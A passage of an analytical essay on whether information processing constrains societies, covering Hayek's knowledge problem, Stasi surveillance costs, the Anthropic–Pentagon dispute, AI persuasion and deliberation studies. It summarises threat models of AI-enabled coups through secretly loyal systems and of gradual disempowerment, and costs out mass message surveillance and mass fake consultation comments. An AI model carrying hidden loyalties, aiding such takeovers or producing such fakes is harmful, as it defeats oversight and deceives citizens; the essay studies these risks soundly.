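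Some individual cases support the same conclusion. At least four chiefdoms ruled the Hawaiian Islands when James Cook arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, Kamehameha I used them to unite the archipelago, years before missionaries gave Hawaiian a written form. The Incas built the only native American empire of more than a million square kilometres. They used llamas to carry loads and knotted cords to keep records, and Shin and colleagues give them a markedly low score on the axis that compares writing and money with size.

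This is substantial evidence against treating information processing as the main thing that held societies back, but it could still have limited growth without driving it. For example, a state could conquer a province with cavalry and later lose it because nobody kept tax records. Turchin and colleagues accept that factors such as infrastructure and money probably help to maintain growth that has other causes. Their method could also miss a limit that matters only for polities of middling complexity, which is where Shin and colleagues think they found one. However, societies may have lacked organisation more than information. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes many societies that shrank because they failed to develop institutions for controlling larger areas.

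The two analyses use the same databank, so they are not independent, and neither covers the period after 1900. They also measure the size and complexity of polities, which are only loosely related to the quality of their decisions, since a king could double his territory without knowing which of his subjects owed him tax.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The socialist calculation debate is a long argument among economists about how much a central authority can decide. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not allocate resources efficiently, because if the state owns every factory and machine, nobody trades them and no market prices form to show what they are worth. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, agreed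 that anyone who had all the relevant information and knew what people wanted would face only a problem of logic, but he denied that a single mind could ever have that information.

Hayek argues that planners lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics can't convey such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek would instead leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices supply the other information that person needs. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Later writers add that much local knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but would struggle to write it down.

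Hayek's objection would hold even for a planner with unlimited processing capacity, since nobody can process knowledge that never arrives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show this with a model of a headquarters and its local managers. As long as the managers cannot hand over what they know, the firm does better if they control the local assets. Capacity becomes important once knowledge can travel. Suppose headquarters can keep track of *K* of the firm's *N* branches. If the managers are alike, central control is certain to be better when

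λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

where λ is the factor by which coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. Take a firm with 100 branches and an α of 0.2. If headquarters can follow only ten branches, coordination has to make effort twelve times as productive before the condition holds. If it can follow all hundred, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

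Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to change both parts of the problem. It can turn local knowledge into data by reading old paperwork and learning skilled workers' habits from transcripts, and it lets a central decision-maker consider far more at once. They predict bigger firms and less freedom for local managers. Some of their best examples are much older than language models. In the 1980s, the computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987.

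Other economists are less sure that knowledge will become centralised. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that a café chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could give a single café owner the same skills, leaving no reason to join the chain. He also has "quibbles" about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed knowledge, but he worries that the companies building such models are centralising information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may struggle with unusual preferences and with rare situations that leave little data, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

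Shops are a favourable case for them, because a till records every sale and the owner of a chain can order its managers to share the figures. A planned economy is harder. A factory manager who expects a higher quota if he reports an idle machine has good reason to hide it, and a computer can't process information it isn't given.

### More information, the same bad decisions

Even when information arrives, it may not improve the decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), criticises what he calls the "naive view of information", according to which enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to power and wisdom. He agrees that large networks of people become powerful, but argues that shared fictions hold them together, so they can be powerful and deluded at the same time. His main examples are Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, which held absurd beliefs yet were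 among the strongest networks humans have ever created. He warns against assuming that such regimes must lose to better-informed rivals.

Harari only has to show that a society can be powerful without being wise. The Nazi and Soviet regimes are examples of this, though they needed facts as well as myths, since building tanks requires accurate information. These examples also count against premise 2. Both regimes employed huge bureaucracies to collect and process information, and their worst decisions followed largely from what their leaders wanted and believed. With more processing capacity, they could have pursued the same aims more efficiently.

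People can also have all the facts and still make a bad collective decision because their interests conflict. Suppose ten countries share a fishery. Each extra boat earns 10 for the country that sends it, but costs every country 2 in lost catch. A country that sends one gains 8, while the group loses 10. If all ten send a boat, each ends up 10 worse off than if none had. Every government can understand this and still send its boat. Better information would help if it exposed cheats and so made an agreement enforceable, but the countries would have to trust whoever counted the boats.

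### Ask what a perfect summary would change

We can separate these cases by imagining that everyone involved in a decision already had an accurate summary, short enough to read, of everything anyone had recorded about it. If they would then act very differently, information processing was the constraint. If they would act much the same, the obstacle was something else, such as conflicting interests, values, distrust or facts that nobody had written down. The summary must contain only recorded facts, because faster processing can't supply facts that someone would first have to collect, for example through a survey or espionage.

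Information processing does limit tax enforcement. A tax authority may hold returns, bank reports and property registers that its staff never have time to compare. Suppose 10 million people file returns, and one in twenty hides income on which they owe $4,000. Those 500,000 people owe $2 billion in total, but the authority has only enough inspectors to audit 100,000 returns a year.

| How inspectors choose returns | Evaders they catch | Tax they recover |
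|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,000 | $20 million |
| By warning signs that are right one time in four | 25,000 | $100 million |
| From a perfect summary | 100,000 | $400 million |

The law and the number of inspectors are the same in every row. Revenue quadruples from the second row to the third, which is the fair comparison because real tax authorities already look for warning signs. The gain remains even if half the evaders deal in unrecorded cash, because the summary still identifies 250,000 others, more than the inspectors can audit. The limit is then the inspectors' time, and after that the courts' time. It could also be political, since a government that doesn't want to tax its supporters can ignore the list. The labour needed for surveillance may have limited governments in a similar way.

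Even a perfect summary of the evidence may not settle a dispute over values. Suppose a parliament has to decide whether doctors may help terminally ill patients to die. The summary would cover how many patients ask for this, how often doctors misjudge how long a patient has left, and what happened in countries that changed the law. Some members would change their votes after reading it, perhaps including one who opposed the bill only because she feared that relatives would pressure patients, and who could now see how often investigators had found this happening. But a member who believes that killing is always wrong, and another who believes that adults may decide about their own deaths, could agree with every line of the summary and still vote as they had intended.

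Many decisions are partly of each kind. The ministry would learn about the blocked culvert from a perfect summary of the replies about the reservoir, and a day's digging to clear it might prevent the next flood. But the ministry would still have to choose between the farm and the town's water supply.

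## Test the claim on surveillance and government

Political police can face the same problem as tax inspectors who have no time to compare every return with every bank report. If a shortage of readers limited how closely governments could watch their critics, AI that reads everything would change what governments can do, and perhaps how long they can stay in power. The risk of such lock-in would support premise 3, that removing the limit on information raises the stakes.

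Rulers have needed enough people to carry out surveillance and enforce their orders, and they have needed those people to obey. Somebody has to overhear a conversation, write it up, find the right file, decide whether the speaker is a threat and make the arrest. A clerk can lose a file on purpose, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include his relatives. AI that reads all records would ease the shortage of people. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, might one day replace the people who could refuse. The evidence is much better for the first change than for the second, because AI can already read text at low cost, but no machines can stand in for a police force.

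### What it took to watch East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. It also ran a network of informers, ordinary people who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their own families. Most estimates put their number between 170,000 and 190,000, though the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in 2013 for about 110,000. For a population of 16 million, the usual figures give

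16,000,000 ÷ (91,000 + 180,000) ≈ 59 people per watcher.

Kowalczuk's estimate raises that to 80, and counting only full-time staff raises it to 176. Many of the staff, including bodyguards, passport officers and a guards regiment, weren't watching anyone.

Suppose a state of the same size wants a model to read everything its people type. Assume each person writes 1,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, and the model reads each person's daily writing in one go and produces a 50-word note on it. Assume also that prices are the same as for the reservoir consultation.

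| Item | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages | 21.3 billion tokens at $2 per million | $42,700 |
| Reading the instructions | 400 tokens per person at $2 per million | $12,800 |
| Writing the notes | 1.07 billion tokens at $10 per million | $10,700 |
| Total | | $66,200 |

That is $24 million a year, or about $1.50 per person. If the model cost ten times as much, it would still be under $250 million. People reading 238 words a minute would need 1.1 million hours to read each day's messages, so 140,000 of them would have to read for eight hours a day, seven days a week. At $30 an hour, they would cost about 500 times as much as the model.

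The calculation leaves out how the state gets the messages. In 1989 most East Germans had no telephone at home, and the Stasi needed informers largely because people said things that nobody wrote down. Phones now record much of what people say without any informer, but a model can't read a message that the state can't decrypt. The state also still needs people to make arrests.

East Germany's collapse suggests that the state's ability to arrest people and have its orders obeyed mattered more than its ability to process information. The Stasi ran one of the densest surveillance systems in history, and in June 1989 it reported that it knew of about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Local commanders had no clear order from Berlin and held back their police and soldiers. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. An AI model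 might have noticed the growing anger sooner, but the Stasi had already reported plenty of it, and more reports would not have made the police and soldiers willing to shoot or the Soviet army willing to help.

### What surveillance has done to people

Surveillance can do lasting harm even if it fails to save the regime. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) measured this harm in eastern Germany after reunification. Each district had its own Stasi administration, and some recruited informers more eagerly than others. The paper therefore compared places close to each other on opposite sides of a district border, where other conditions were similar. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already troubled.

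Where the Stasi had spied more heavily, people trusted each other and public institutions less, long after the Stasi had gone. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. These are large harms, but they fit a turning point rather than a precipice, because East Germans lived with them under a different government that they could vote out. It is also unclear whether AI would do the same damage. People learned under the Stasi that a friend might be an informer. If a model read their messages instead, they would have no reason to suspect their friends, although they might learn to keep quiet.

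Evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from China and predates 2025. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition systems, and found that officials bought more of these systems after unrest in their area. They then used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, since people protest less in the rain. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets increased protest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won contracts also went on to develop more products for both police and commercial customers, and were more likely to export.

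This is probably the best evidence for the surveillance version of premise 3, because it measures what happened to unrest and not only what officials hoped for. But places that bought cameras may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, and a count of unrest based on news reports will fall if censorship improves. Suppressing protests in a city for a few years is also much less than making a regime permanent. Finally, the evidence concerns facial recognition, which identifies people in a crowd, rather than language models, which can read what people write.

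Officials want to use language models for surveillance, and some uses are documented, but there is little measurement of how well they work or what effects they have. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, that had used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that searched Western social media for protests about China. Axios reported the following month that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, to find apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could cancel. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described Chinese work on models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor what their speakers write. With such models, a police force that needed Tibetan-speaking officers to read Tibetan messages could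 manage with far fewer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 a refusal by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help with surveillance led to a court case. The company had supplied American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

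Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said he supported AI for foreign intelligence but thought mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His main worry was that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He thought that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

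Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, told the public that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to DW. He described the demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its AI as "common-sense" and said that no company would tell the Pentagon how to run its operations, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026). Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said that unelected executives should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

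Amodei and Parnell could both be right if they meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping millions of Americans' calls without warrants is illegal. But Amodei thinks the law is behind in an area that includes buying the location records of millions of phones and asking a model who attended a protest and later visited a newspaper office. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader said that building profiles of millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical". That seems too strong, because data brokers were selling profiles on that scale long before language models existed. Language models add the ability to read free text, such as messages and reports, and combine it with those records.

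The dispute shows more about a supplier's ability to refuse than about surveillance, since neither side claimed that the Department had already used Claude to watch Americans. Anthropic was like the clerk who won't open the file, and its position turned out to be weak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Department typed into Claude and could not switch off a model once the Department had installed it. Hegseth told the company in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A government that wants a model needs only one willing supplier, or a free model that anyone can download, whereas recruiting 180,000 Stasi informers meant persuading 180,000 people.

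Refusing also had serious consequences for Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label it a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Hegseth had earlier raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

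The company sued in two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while accepting that the Department may choose its own suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. They thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work, whatever the company's motives. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic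 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to build profiles of its citizens. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should decide this, so that privacy does not depend on private agreements between a few officials and executives. Both he and Hegseth object to letting a company set such limits.

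### When rulers no longer need people to obey

Surveillance could lead to lock-in through the second kind of dependence. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start by observing that nobody has ever seized or kept a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can resist or stay at home, as conscripts and civil servants have done in several failed coups. If AI systems could do their work, a handful of supporters might be enough.

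They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, and then ignore the constitution. Someone inside an AI company or a government could build secret loyalties into systems that others then install throughout the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond. The three researchers recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single group have exclusive access to the best systems.

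This advice is hard to follow in the case against the Pentagon. A refusal that a company builds into a military model might stop a president from using it against Congress, but the generals who install the model have to trust that the company has built in nothing else. The appeals judges treated the possibility of such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier, and the Department might be unable to tell a model with principled objections from one with undisclosed loyalties until it disobeyed. Publishing the model's rules and letting outsiders test for undisclosed ones would help with both worries. Hegseth's strategy leans toward speed over such checks. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

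*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it. Governments have had to consider their citizens' interests to some extent because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If machines produce most of the wealth and do most of the fighting, a government loses much less by neglecting its citizens. Each step can be sensible on its own. A ministry might replace its benefits clerks because software is cheaper, and a party might use a model to draft its laws. After some decades of such changes, voters could find that they no longer have any influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could amount to an existential catastrophe even without a sudden advance in AI.

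Surveillance would matter here mainly because it could stop people from organising to reverse the process. But the argument describes incentives, which don't always determine what states do. Modern states spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight, because pensioners vote. Anyone who expects gradual disempowerment has to explain why elections would stop having this effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human influence over culture and the state would weaken along with the importance of human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

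### False alarms

One reply to fears of total surveillance is that it would produce more mistakes than the state could handle. Suppose a state of 16 million people has 2,500 active dissidents, roughly the number the Stasi counted in 1989, and uses a model to look for them in everyone's messages. The model identifies 99 percent of the dissidents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged |
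|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | 2,500 | 2,475 |
| Everyone else | 15,997,500 | 159,975 |
| Total | 16,000,000 | 162,450 |

Only about 1.5 percent of the people the model flags are dissidents, even though the model is 99 percent accurate. This is because the base rate, the share of the population that the police are looking for, is tiny, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

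How much this protects anybody depends on what the state does next. If officers spend ten hours checking each flag, a single search takes 1.6 million hours, or about 800 officers for a year, whom the Stasi could easily have spared. If the model instead searched every day and made new mistakes each time, the checking would need some 200,000 officers at once, more than twice the Stasi's staff. A second model could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, 60 percent of the people flagged by both would be dissidents. In practice, though, both models may well misread the same sarcastic message in the same way.

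False alarms also matter less to a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people. A democracy searching for terrorists has to justify each arrest to a judge. A dictator may benefit when everyone fears arrest, at least until so many loyal citizens are in prison that the others see no benefit in loyalty. The base rate is therefore a good argument against mass screening where courts work, but a weaker one elsewhere.

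### Courts, leaks and rival states

Anthropic's victory in California shows that courts can restrain a government, but the judgment took six months and the case is not over. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. The law could still do a great deal to limit surveillance. A statute requiring a warrant for purchased location data would remove some of the data available for analysis, however good the models become. In their request to take part in the case, two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also pointed to how much data the Department and other agencies already collect.

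Citizens and journalists can also use AI to read documents cheaply. For the Panama Papers, the 2016 investigation of offshore companies, more than 370 journalists spent about a year on 11.5 million leaked documents. If the documents averaged 500 words, a model charging $2 per million tokens could read them all for roughly $15,000. At that price, a local newspaper could afford to investigate a government's contracts or an official's property. But reporters have to wait for a leak or win a freedom-of-information case, while a state can buy records, demand them or pass a law to collect them. The lower price therefore helps both, but it helps the state more because the state has more data to read.

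Other states also limit a government's control. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left despite the Stasi's extensive files. A regime with perfect control at home can still lose a war or fall behind economically. Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on economic failure, since they found that companies that worked for the Chinese police became more innovative. Rivalry between states also gives governments a reason to adopt AI before they have worked out how to control it. Hegseth justified his order as part of a race in which "speed wins".

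### Longer is not the same as permanent

It is established that AI makes surveillance cheaper, at least for text that the state already holds. *AI-tocracy* gives fairly good evidence that an older kind of AI helped officials suppress unrest. The claim that AI could make regimes permanent so far rests only on argument, and simple arithmetic shows how much that argument has to establish.

A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. East Germany lasted 41 years. If AI halved the yearly risk, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, which would be terrible for two generations but would not be lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, roughly 29 times lower than the original 2 percent, and the risk would have to stay that low through every succession, famine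 and war.

Watching the public can't achieve that by itself, because the public seldom brings down a dictator. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, of whom coups removed 205 and popular uprisings only 32. AI can also read the generals' messages, but somebody has to run that system, and if Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, that person would be unusually well placed to carry out a coup.

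## Test the claim on public debate and persuasion

Where citizens can vote a government out, its hold on power depends on their beliefs, and its decisions depend partly on whether officials know those beliefs. AI could read thousands of opinions to help people find common ground and help officials learn what the public thinks, but it could also write thousands of messages that mislead voters or hide their real views among invented ones. Either use would widen the gap between the best and worst outcomes of a public decision, as premise 3 requires, although better decisions would also make the worst outcomes less likely. How much this supports the premise depends on how large the effects are outside experiments and whether people can undo them.

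### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Typically, five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the drafts that do best. The members then rank these themselves, criticise the winner and vote on a set of revised statements.

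Suppose the second model predicts these rankings for three drafts:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower the age now | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age now |
| 1 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age now | Keep it at 18 |

The trial wins, although only one of the five members likes it best, because three prefer it to lowering the age now and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. If only first choices counted, the two opposing drafts would tie. The system's voting rule always picks a draft that beats every other one head to head, if such a draft exists. The rule uses only the order of each member's preferences, so nobody gains extra weight by claiming to feel more strongly.

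The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, the machine and a group member each wrote a statement. The member had some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's advantage was modest, and none of the human mediators was a professional.

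The groups also became less divided. In one set, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent, whereas people who only read each other's paragraphs moved no closer together. Groups seem to have converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so a good summary may matter more than who writes it. The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and the first drafts gave their views a matching weight. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36 percent.

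Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions about Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

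*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the system's developers, counts this assembly as a replication, but outsiders did not run it. The paper also suggests a way to go beyond groups of five. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. For a million people, this would take six levels and 111,111 statements. An unusual point with a 90 percent chance of surviving each level would have a 73 percent chance of reaching the final statement for a thousand people, but only 53 percent for a million. Residents could at least inspect the statements at every level, whereas with a single summary of 1,000 opinions, it is already hard to tell whether the system made some of them up.

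Political theorists object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas did not say deliberation should aim at consensus, and argues that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) complains that the machine gives humans a secondary role. These objections are strong if a government treats the machine's statement as the public's decision, but weaker if a parliament uses it to open a debate, since a statement can also record remaining disagreements.

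The objections are stronger still for systems that replace the participants. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and later uses them to join debates. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Average similarity was 0.75 for the first group and 0.65 for the second, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words.

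In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, one for each person's initial answer. The agents reached full consensus much more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the more careful comparisons, and their consensus did not indicate whether the group was right. A government that consulted such agents instead of people might well overestimate how much the public agrees, although a logic puzzle differs from a political dispute.

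### Sorting what people tell the government

The UK government already uses an AI tool, Consult, to sort replies from real people. According to *Consult*, a description by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the tool classifies each reply by whether it supports a proposal, suggests topics, merges duplicates, rewords the topics neutrally and assigns the replies to them.

Officials measure the result with an F1 score, which penalises a tool for adding wrong topics and for missing right ones. If reviewers attach ten topics to a batch of replies, Consult also attaches ten, and eight of them match, the score is 0.8. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, for a review of the water industry, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against human reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. In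 a larger test on disability benefits, the UK government reports that 125 people checked 87,738 responses and left Consult's topics unchanged for 73 percent of them, while two reviewers chose identical topics for 65 percent.

These are good results, but a reviewer who starts from the machine's answer may let a doubtful label stand. The Department for Transport therefore evaluated a similar tool both against analysts who had not seen its output and with reviewers who corrected it. Also, if two careful readers often disagree about what a reply means, a machine can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still be unreliable.

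Average agreement also reveals little about rare replies, such as those from the ten engineers who notice a flaw in the dam. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted the water review's more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking its work. If the experts had looked at every response in that time, they would have had 1.6 seconds for each. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that summaries tend to lose such uncommon views, and that most public bodies lack the staff to audit the tools they buy.

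Weinberg also describes uses that would have been very hard without AI. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long replies about a disputed piece of land, and California used similar tools to consult residents on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Officials learn more about what people want this way, but they can still ignore it, so this helps only where a government was willing to listen and lacked the time.

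### Persuasion by volume

The same ability to handle large amounts of information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved about 9 points further toward the model's position than those of people who had no such conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

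Tailoring arguments with information about each person added less than half a point to the persuasive effect in these experiments, although many people fear AI will sway voters this way. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 percent more persuasive than just asking it to persuade. Extra training could also make a small, freely available model as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the previous year, so safeguards at the largest companies would not stop a determined campaign.

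The more persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. A language model that could search the web rated 81 percent of all the claims as accurate, and on a sample its ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 16 points. It made 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one false claim. Lying does not seem to make a model more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts became no more convincing. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

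Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went on to compare newer models with skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations, and the persuaders included 56 debaters who had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. This is how far the human persuaders moved opinion, in points on the same 100-point scale:

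| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI was about four points ahead of them.

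The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human speed and length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Under the human limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is unusually direct evidence that information processing is the cause of the advantage, which is one of the four conditions for the strong claim.

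The AI was also better at persuading people to give money, at least in small amounts. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who talked with a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the later study again, mostly about ten months after their political discussions. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If the AI's effect had kept fading at the first-month rate from the 2025 experiments, almost nothing would have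 been left after ten months, so a small part may last. However, the two studies used different models, and the true remaining effect could be as low as 0.4 points.

### Inventing the public

A campaign that can't persuade people can fake their support. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received millions of fake ones. New York's attorney general later found that firms working for the broadband industry had submitted comments in the names of real people without their consent. On the other side, a college student used simple software to submit millions of comments under invented names. None of this required a language model. The commission went on to repeal the rule, as it had proposed before anyone commented.

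Many of the fakes repeated stock phrases, which helped researchers find them. A language model can word every comment differently. At the price used for the reservoir consultation, $10 per million tokens written, a million different 200-word replies would cost about $2,700, roughly what the ministry would pay to process them. If 60 percent of 100,000 genuine replies opposed the reservoir and a developer added 100,000 fake ones in favour, opposition would appear to the minister to be 30 percent, even if Consult sorted every reply accurately.

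AI accounts could also imitate a public on social media. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms" of AI agents that work together and mimic the way people influence each other. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the word only for agents that keep up identities or roles, share information, adapt to reactions and pursue a goal with some independence. Accounts with invented personalities do not count if people still direct most of their activity. The parts of such swarms are emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

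Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports of simpler activity, in which political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. The reports show that the method is in use, but not how many people it reaches or whether it works on them. Autonomy hardly matters for flooding a consultation, though, because one person with a list of names could direct the whole operation.

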